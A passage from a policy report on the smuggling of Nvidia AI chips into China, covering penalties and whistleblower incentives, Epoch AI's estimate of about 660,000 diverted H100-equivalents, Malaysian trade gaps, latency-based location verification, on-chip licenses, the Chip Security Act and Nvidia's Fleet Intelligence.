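Fines should work better on server makers and distributors, which have assets and much less to gain. Suppose a seller earns a 10% margin on an ordinary sale. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of 40% of the sale price would cancel its expected profit, and the legal maximum is far higher. Proving that the seller knew where the servers were going is harder than setting a large enough fine. An employee paid by commission may also take risks that the company would not.

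Some companies have recovered easily from smaller penalties. Supermicro settled a case over exports to Iran in 2006, and Fortune (2026) reports that the fines were described at the time as enough to deter others.

### Prison, lost supply and whistleblowers

The threat of prison can deter people who wouldn't be affected by a fine on their company. In the Supermicro case, the charge of conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracy charges carry up to five years each. But prosecutors have to catch the defendant, which can be hard, as Chang's case shows, and vendors in China are not breaking Chinese law by selling the chips. The time limit for pursuing export violations can also run out, and in February 2026 David Peters, a senior BIS official, urged Congress to extend it from five years to ten.

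The threat of losing access to chips may deter a real company more than a fine would. A server maker that Nvidia refused to supply would have little AI business left, and BIS can also issue orders that bar a violator from exporting. Losing access matters less to a front company with no other business because its owners can register another, though a company the size of Megaspeed would be much harder to replace.

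Whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection without hundreds of new agents. Moving servers in bulk involves warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and salespeople, and any of them might report it. CNAS recommends a reward program like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. On a $200 million fine, that would be $20 million to $60 million, probably more than most participants would earn by keeping quiet. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a program in April 2025. CNAS also proposes letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

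More investigators might also pay for themselves. Arguing for the 2027 budget, Lutnick told Congress that each enforcement agent brings in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines every year (Roll Call, 2026). That is plausible for agents who pursue large companies, but those who stop shell companies may collect little money and still do more to keep chips out of China. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* warns that government training for exporters has slowed as fines have risen. Without training, staff at an honest distributor could miss the signs that a buyer is a front company.

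### Whether policing only moves the trade

Critics of stricter policing can argue that smugglers will move to other countries. The known cases already involve Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which gives smugglers a reason to look for buyers elsewhere. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, told Congress that smugglers also adapt to inspections, and argued that China could reasonably expect to find leaks as long as BIS lacked resources. The known cases don't prove that earlier enforcement drove smugglers from one country to another, since they seem to have used several routes at once.

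Moving costs money, however, because a smuggler needs a new company, new brokers and a seller willing to deal with them. For a large order, the buyer also needs a believable data center, since an order for 10,000 servers looks odd in a country without the capacity to run them. A small front, such as Hsu's vacant office, is much cheaper. Stricter policing may therefore push smugglers toward smaller orders, which would make it harder for one group to collect enough chips for a large cluster.

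Higher costs also reach the final buyer. At 1.5 to 2 times list price, a Chinese company gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for its money. If policing drove the price to three times list, it would get a third as many. That would help a government trying to keep China behind, even if smugglers kept operating. But the markup would be double what it is at twice list price, so the fine needed to deter a smuggler with a 25% chance of detection would rise to eight times the value of the goods.

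A high price does less to prevent a single unlicensed cluster. Epoch AI's figures for Company-1 imply a list price of about $18,000 per H100 equivalent, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $1.8 billion at that price and $2.7 billion to $3.5 billion from smugglers. A government or a very large company could afford the difference, and would fail only if it couldn't find enough chips for sale.

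## How many chips are diverted

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every estimate combines the cases that have become public with a guess about the rest. Epoch AI published the most detailed study in April 2026. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Smuggled chips leave a lawful supply chain and then reach users in China, usually through a seller. Epoch AI therefore estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from reports of diverted or missing chips and from the Chinese resale market. In theory, the two estimates should roughly agree.

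### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The servers that Company-1 bought from Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the chips missing at Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) make up almost 90% of that total. The other ten cases are much smaller, and one involves only six chips.

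The list may overstate some cases, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It also leaves out all the smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch AI corrects for both problems, in essence like this:

estimated total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The first correction depends on the evidence in each case. Because the Supermicro case led to an indictment, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China. The Megaspeed allegation comes from press reports, so Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips having gone there. It then reduces the total by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

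The detection rate is much harder to estimate because nobody has measured it. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trade because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier deals. The study's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a technical note gives 10% to 60%.

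A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on this guess. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro servers (106,000 H100e), half of Megaspeed's missing chips (55,000) and everything in the smaller cases (30,000) reached China. That makes 191,000 H100e, or about 153,000 after the 20% reduction. The table divides the 153,000 by different detection rates.

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) | Share of the world's stock |
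| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 7% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 310,000 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 0.9% |

The range is close to Epoch AI's range for this method, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million chips with a median of 530,000. The facts of a single case affect the total less. At a 25% detection rate, leaving out Megaspeed would lower the simplified total to about 430,000, and counting all of its missing chips would raise it to 790,000.

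Those chips may not be missing. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many were there. Grunewald gives a reason to doubt Nvidia's account. Nvidia had told US officials that it had been to eight data center operators, but two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

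A 25% detection rate implies that about 460,000 H100e were diverted without being detected. That would take about four more schemes the size of Company-1's, or some 260 the size of Hao Global's. Hundreds of small schemes seem easier to hide than four very large ones. But if large schemes are much more likely to be detected, the known cases may already account for most of the diverted chips, in which case 25% would be too low.

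The comparison with tax evasion also has a weakness. Tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to find evasion they would otherwise miss, but nobody has published a similar audit of chips. If BIS picked 1,000 exported AI servers at random and couldn't find 50 of them, it could conclude that roughly 4% to 6% of such exports had gone missing, without guessing a detection rate.

### Counting sellers in China

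Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and journalists can count the dealers. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers might have been advertising the same servers.

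Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of dealers by their sales:

estimated total = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

The estimate assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024. For 2025, when journalists reported less about the number of dealers, it widens the range to 20 to 200. Each dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips in an ordinary year. Dealers handle about 82% of all smuggled chips, and buyers arrange the rest themselves.

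Seventy-five dealers, twice the low figure for 2024 and half the high one, would account for 120,000 chips at 1,600 each. Dividing by 82% raises that to about 146,000 for the year. The average per dealer is probably higher than 1,600 because a few dealers are very large. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, while the US government was restricting H20 sales. Epoch AI allows for dealers of that size during those months.

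Sales per dealer are the weakest input, since the high figure is almost 60 times the low one. By this method, Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole period is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined median is 660,000

Both ranges come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to show how widely the totals vary. Epoch AI then averages the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the known cases.

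The combined median is 660,000, which is above the 615,000 midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000, even though the extra weight on the known cases should pull it below the midpoint. It is higher because very high totals are further from the median than very low ones. For example, if each method gave 400,000, 600,000 or 1 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 600,000. But the median of the averages across the nine equally likely pairs of results would be 700,000, because a high result raises an average by more than a low one reduces it. The increase comes from averaging and isn't evidence of more smuggling.

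Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme result from one method is usually combined with a more moderate one from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The methods probably share some errors, because both use the same five small cases and journalists supplied much of the evidence for each.

### How independent the estimates are

CNAS and ChinaTalk had already made their own estimates. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes for 2024. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities of chips directly from server builders or chipmakers, and ship some of them out. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and ran its own simulation for 2025.

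The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figures into H100e.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
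| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more powerful chips. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips were from the H100's generation, while CNAS estimates 67%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. ChinaTalk also counted each of CNAS's roughly 140,000 chips as an H100, although a third of them were older A100s. Correcting for that would lower ChinaTalk's cumulative total to about 415,000 H100e.

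This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS total for 2024 outright, and Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers and its usual range for sales per dealer from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS would therefore affect all three estimates. They also rely on many of the same news reports, and both later studies use the Supermicro case.

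One new case can change the estimate a lot. Adding the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. But finding another scheme doesn't necessarily raise the total, because it may be part of the smuggling that analysts had already assumed was there.

In November 2026, The Information reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than in all of Epoch AI's cases combined. Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Grunewald notes that some of the chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

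Suppose the report is accurate, the chips are not in the other cases, and they moved before 2026. After the same 20% reduction, they would add about 770,000 H100e to the simplified total if detection stayed at 25%. If they were instead part of the 460,000 H100e that had gone unnoticed, the total would stay at 610,000 and the detection rate would rise to over half. The report alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

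### Trade records from Malaysia

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or prosecutors. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so an analyst can compare their figures. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, makes this comparison for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

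Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction, because the exporter has a strong reason to disguise the servers in Malaysia, while a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. In October 2026, Malaysian officials seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Some servers have certainly reached China through Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian buyer.

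Innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Supermicro's new capacity in the state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, but these would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

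International trade codes also can't separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas' *ai compute supply chain*. Prices would help tell them apart, because AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case were worth about $540,000 each.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the list price that Epoch AI's figures imply for Company-1. If China recorded the servers at the smugglers' price, which can be twice as high, the gap would represent about 90,000. Because smugglers also use other countries, either figure is consistent with a total of 660,000, but also with 400,000 or 1 million. The trade data make large-scale smuggling more likely but do little to narrow the estimate.

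Counting only shipments whose paperwork names the chips would miss almost all diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

### What 660,000 H100e means

Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. The 90% range is about 1.3% to 7.3%. If one group could gather all the diverted chips, a leak of more than 0.45% would be enough for an unlicensed cluster of 100,000 H100e, and even the low end of Epoch's range is nearly three times that threshold.

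Chinese companies have gathered some of the diverted chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports several large clusters in China that use smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, although industry insiders say these fall far short of training demand. Nvidia would not service such clusters, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers could repair them.

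The uncertainty about smuggling matters more for a government that wants to keep five times as much computing power as China. China's legally owned chips, plus the chips it rents according to ChinaTalk's April estimate, make up about 10% of the world's computing power. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to about 13%, just under the 14% ceiling for that goal. Using Epoch AI's high estimate instead raises it to about 17%.

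Smuggling matters more to China than a share of 3% might suggest. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own production. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e would make smuggled chips about a third of the total inside China, with a range from a fifth to over half. The central estimate falls to less than a quarter if chips rented abroad are also counted. ChinaTalk counts rented chips and estimates less smuggling, which implies a share of about a sixth.

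Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds. Most of the increase in computing power came from newer, more powerful chips. The world's stock of AI computing power also roughly tripled in 2025, so the smuggled share may have changed little.

### Estimates that reach into 2026

Epoch AI's study stops at the end of 2025, and its predictions are cautious. Investigators had recently disrupted several large smuggling operations, and the US government had formally loosened its export rules, but it was unclear how many more chips China would get legally.

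The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a larger figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the figure excludes compliant chips such as the H20 and comes from a model that tracks the production and destinations of AI chips.

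Converting gigawatts into computing power requires more guesswork. Tom's Hardware divides the 1.5 gigawatts by the rated power of the chips alone, which gives about 2.1 million chips if all are H200s (2.1 million H100e) or 1.5 million if all are B200s (about 3.75 million H100e). If the 1.5 gigawatts instead covers whole servers, and all the chips are H100s that each account for about 1.28 kilowatts of server power, the total is about 1.2 million H100e.

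The world's stock should reach roughly 45 million H100e by the end of 2026, so these conversions imply that 3% to 8% of it has been diverted. At the low end, smuggling would have kept pace with Epoch AI's central estimate. At the high end, either smuggling would have grown much faster than the supply of chips, or Epoch AI's estimate would have been too low from the start.

Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS model, estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the same month, puts rented chips at about a fifth. If both are right and use similar totals, smuggled chips make up somewhat more than a quarter.

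## Tracking chips after delivery

Smuggling estimates rely heavily on guesswork, partly because owners rarely have to show where their chips are. If they did, a regulator could count missing chips directly and start looking for them sooner. Location verification is technical proof that a chip is at or near the location its owner claims.

### How a reply time limits distance

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data center. They are also easy to fake, for as little as $200 according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. IAPS recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message, since no signal can travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later plan with the same title, explains how to build such a system. In simplified form, a check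 has five steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds. Most AI chips can't communicate over the internet themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages on.
3. The landmark server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
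4. The server repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, since congestion on the network can only make a reply slower.
5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be within the maximum distance of all of them.

The maximum distance follows from the time:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

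Some links, such as radio, are faster than fiber. A stricter check therefore uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. This raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

| Round trip from Singapore | Limit in fiber | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
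| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a link faster than fiber |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

Any time the chip spends signing its response counts as travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, assuming the signal travels through fiber, so the chip's software has to answer quickly.

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could still be outside Singapore, since much of Malaysia and Indonesia is also within 1,000 km and the Malaysian state of Johor is just across a narrow strait. The method is much better at showing that a chip is outside China than at showing that it is still in the building named on its license. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that even in good conditions the method is accurate only to about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid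 News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

A chip's location is harder to verify in places close to China. Taiwan is about 130 km from the mainland at the narrowest point, so a landmark server on that coast would need to get a chip's reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland by the stricter test. A regulator would need many landmark servers near such borders.

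A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls reply times one-sided evidence. A regulator would have to require owners to explain any chip that could not produce a fast enough reply.

### What the proof depends on

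Location checks require the chip's key to stay secret. If someone copied the key, a computer in Singapore could answer the checks for a chip in Shanghai. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

The landmark servers also have to be trustworthy, because anyone who controls one can report false times. A system with many servers can still work if a few report false times. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker, for example, might not want to discover that a large customer is smuggling chips.

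Supporters of location checks often argue that an attacker can only add delay, as does *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). This is true if the regulator uses the physical speed limit, but many systems get more precise results by assuming typical internet speeds, which are lower. An owner with an unusually fast private line could then make a chip appear closer than it is. Using the physical limit avoids this problem but gives a wider possible area, which is acceptable for telling Singapore from China but much less so for telling Taiwan from China.

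Finally, the chip has to be switched on and connected. Servers in a warehouse or a shipping container can't reply, and some secure data centers have no outside connection. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so silence is weak evidence of smuggling. Suppose 2% of honestly held chips are silent on a given day and smugglers have diverted another 0.45%, all of which are silent too. Fewer than one in five silent chips would then have been diverted. Repeating the check helps, because most of the honestly held chips will eventually come back online.

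Physical trackers can cover part of the gap before installation. US authorities have secretly put them in some high-risk shipments, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Location checks could not have tracked the boxed servers in the Supermicro case while they were allegedly being shipped to China. But if every new chip had to complete a check at its approved site within, say, 60 days of delivery, thousands of missed checks would have been hard to explain.

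### Tests and costs

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on Nvidia's H100, using landmark servers on Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes tests on rented chips that identified each chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a built-in key. The tests located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km and an older V100, whose nearest landmark server was farther away, to within 298 km.

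Either result would be precise enough to tell Singapore from mainland China. But the fingerprinting method is meant for operators who cooperate, and both demonstrations involved far fewer than the millions of chips a regulator would have to check.

The equipment is cheap compared with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of developing the chip software at under $1 million. A network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. The higher figure is the price of roughly 310 AI chips at $40,000 each. CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial," and expects that officials would also need to inspect sites in person when results are suspicious.

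### Registers and random checks

A regulator can't tell that a chip is in the wrong place without knowing where it should be. The simplest solution is a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved site. Phone networks can already check a phone's identity number against a similar register and refuse service if the phone has been reported stolen.

BIS has no such register for AI chips. Its license and export records show what companies have shipped over time, but not what is in each data center now. BIS requires some data centers with advance approval to keep inventories and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others. CSET recommends making one organization responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Otherwise a seller could lose track of a chip and say the next owner was responsible for it.

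With a register, an inspector can learn a lot from a small sample. If the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (share of chips present)^(number checked)

If 5% of the chips are missing, checking 59 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, of finding at least one gap. The number hardly depends on how many chips there are, so 59 checks work about as well for 2 million chips as for 2,000. Smaller gaps need larger samples:

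| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.45% | about 665 |

The last row uses the tolerable leakage from the earlier example of preventing any unlicensed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. In principle, a few hundred honest checks could detect even a leak that small, but they would not show how large it was or where the chips had gone. A sample of 59 chips drawn from a whole country would also not clear any particular owner. Checking 59 chips at each of 100 companies would take 5,900 checks.

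The inspector has to choose each chip separately. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so inspecting 59 chips in eight servers is more like making eight checks. If 5% of servers are missing, the chance of finding a missing one falls to about 34%.

The calculation also assumes that the owner can't swap or relabel chips. The Supermicro defendants allegedly did this with their replica servers. If convincing replicas replaced half of the missing 5% of chips, 59 checks would find a gap only 78% of the time. If replicas replaced all the missing chips, the checks would find nothing. Reading a label is therefore not enough. A better test is to switch the chip on and have it sign a random number with its key.

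Short notice matters too, since an owner given a week might borrow chips from elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would be only a small burden because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so removing another 59 would be manageable. But a data center with 10,000 chips would replace only about 45, so removing another 59 would more than double its work.

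Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could use AI to fake the footage. The inspector can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a certain rack or hold up a code.

### Licenses built into chips

A smuggled chip keeps working even after a regulator notices it is missing. Under a time-limited hardware license, the chip would run only with a digitally signed permission, valid for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing. When the permission ran out, the chip would stop working until its owner obtained a new one. The owner could load the permission as a file, so the chip would not need a constant internet connection.

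Such licenses would work even on diverted chips that nobody could find. A server smuggled to China would become useless once its license expired, unless someone there could break the lock.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares several ways of building the necessary controls:

- **Many small locks.** Each lock would block part of the chip's circuitry unless it had a valid license. A lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Spreading them across the chip means that an attacker must defeat many locks, but it also leaves them physically exposed.
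- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-resistant case would monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but breaking it would defeat the whole system, and it might slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** Chips like the H100 already count their operations for engineers who are looking for faults. Using these counters would be cheapest, but software can reach them and their designers did not mean them to resist tampering.

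No working prototype of such on-chip controls exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) advocates hardware licenses as part of a system for pausing AI development, but acknowledges that mechanisms involving hardware changes may not be ready to deploy.

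Older chips would still work without a license, and by the end of 2026 there should be enough of them for about 450 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Hardware licenses would also give their issuer the power to shut down data centers in other countries, which many governments would find much harder to accept than a location check.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification within 180 days. It also would have required a study of stronger measures, which the government could then impose within two years.

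The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that location checks are only one of about four options. Periodic on-site audits or inventories would also qualify, and so would some certifications by American companies that control the chips. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

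The bill can't be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as a remote kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a certain area. Commerce therefore could not use the bill to require time-limited hardware licenses.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. The one-year deadline is also long for this industry. At its 2026 pace, Nvidia would make another 23 million H100-equivalents in that time. Commerce could fix both problems by acting early and requiring random checks.

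The version that lawmakers agreed in December 2026 to add to the annual defense bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland.

Industry groups have long doubted that tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track chips, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

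### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional software service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can show the country where a chip is running, according to Wccftech.

On each server, the customer installs a small program that reports the chips' condition to Nvidia's service. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can see what it collects. On newer chips, the service also checks, daily or on request, that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. The chip signs a description of its hardware and software, and Nvidia compares this with the values it expects. This check doesn't show where the chip is, so Nvidia estimates the location from the data that the chip reports and from network delays, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes.

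In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll in Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, to become official partners. On November 30 it said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026). Even if all were B300s, 100,000 chips would be only about 340,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of Nvidia's expected 2026 production.

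Nvidia did not announce when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. The requirement does not seem to cover other kinds of buyer, such as universities and telephone companies, so a front company could pose as one. The data also go first to the operator. Customers can use them to prove a chip's location to BIS in an audit, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS would see them at other times.

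The signed identity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It doesn't cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and probably made up most of the chips smuggled to China in 2024. Researchers have shown, however, that location checks can work on an H100.

Some sellers may welcome the software if it gets their customers approved faster. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install it if that helped. He also worried that the new US rules were slowing honest customers and "vilifying an entire region."

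### The dispute over backdoors

Opponents of tracking argue that a chip that reports to an outside server gives hackers another way in. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, replies that chips already have secure channels for proving their identity, and that a location check would not slow the chip or need access to a customer's data or calculations.

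That reply answers the charge that tracking requires a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, but tracking software could still have ordinary bugs. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a different Nvidia monitoring tool, that let outsiders crash the monitoring. Lava also found that operators had left data from more than 12,000 Nvidia chips open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. The chips included 32 B300s at Chinese internet addresses, although Lava warned that an address doesn't prove where a chip is. Tracking software would need the same careful maintenance as any other program on a valuable server.

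A deeper concern is that foreign customers may stop trusting American chips. CSIS compares tracking to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US-backed encryption device that gave the government a way to read private messages. Foreign competitors used the backlash to sell alternatives. CSIS also notes that some European countries have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because the US controls their software.

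The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that without tracking, the government must either tolerate smuggling or restrict sales to whole regions. BIS has already imposed license requirements on Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because of the risk of diversion. A buyer there might prefer a location check to a long wait for a license. Few customers could easily switch suppliers anyway, since Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's, but buyers' trust will matter more if competitors catch up.

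China raised similar concerns about the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. In July 2025, weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks." It cited claims by American experts that chips could track their users or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A location check requires neither, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm what an American chip does. China's government also has its own reasons to steer companies toward domestic chips, so its complaint is weak evidence that tracking is unsafe. It is still good evidence that tracking can reduce Nvidia's sales.

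Other critics say that tracking would achieve too little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location doesn't show whom it serves, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a Chinese one. A capable government might also fool the checks. Tracking could still deter smugglers if it made detection more likely. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% would halve the fine needed to cancel a smuggler's expected profit, which could bring that fine within the legal maximum.

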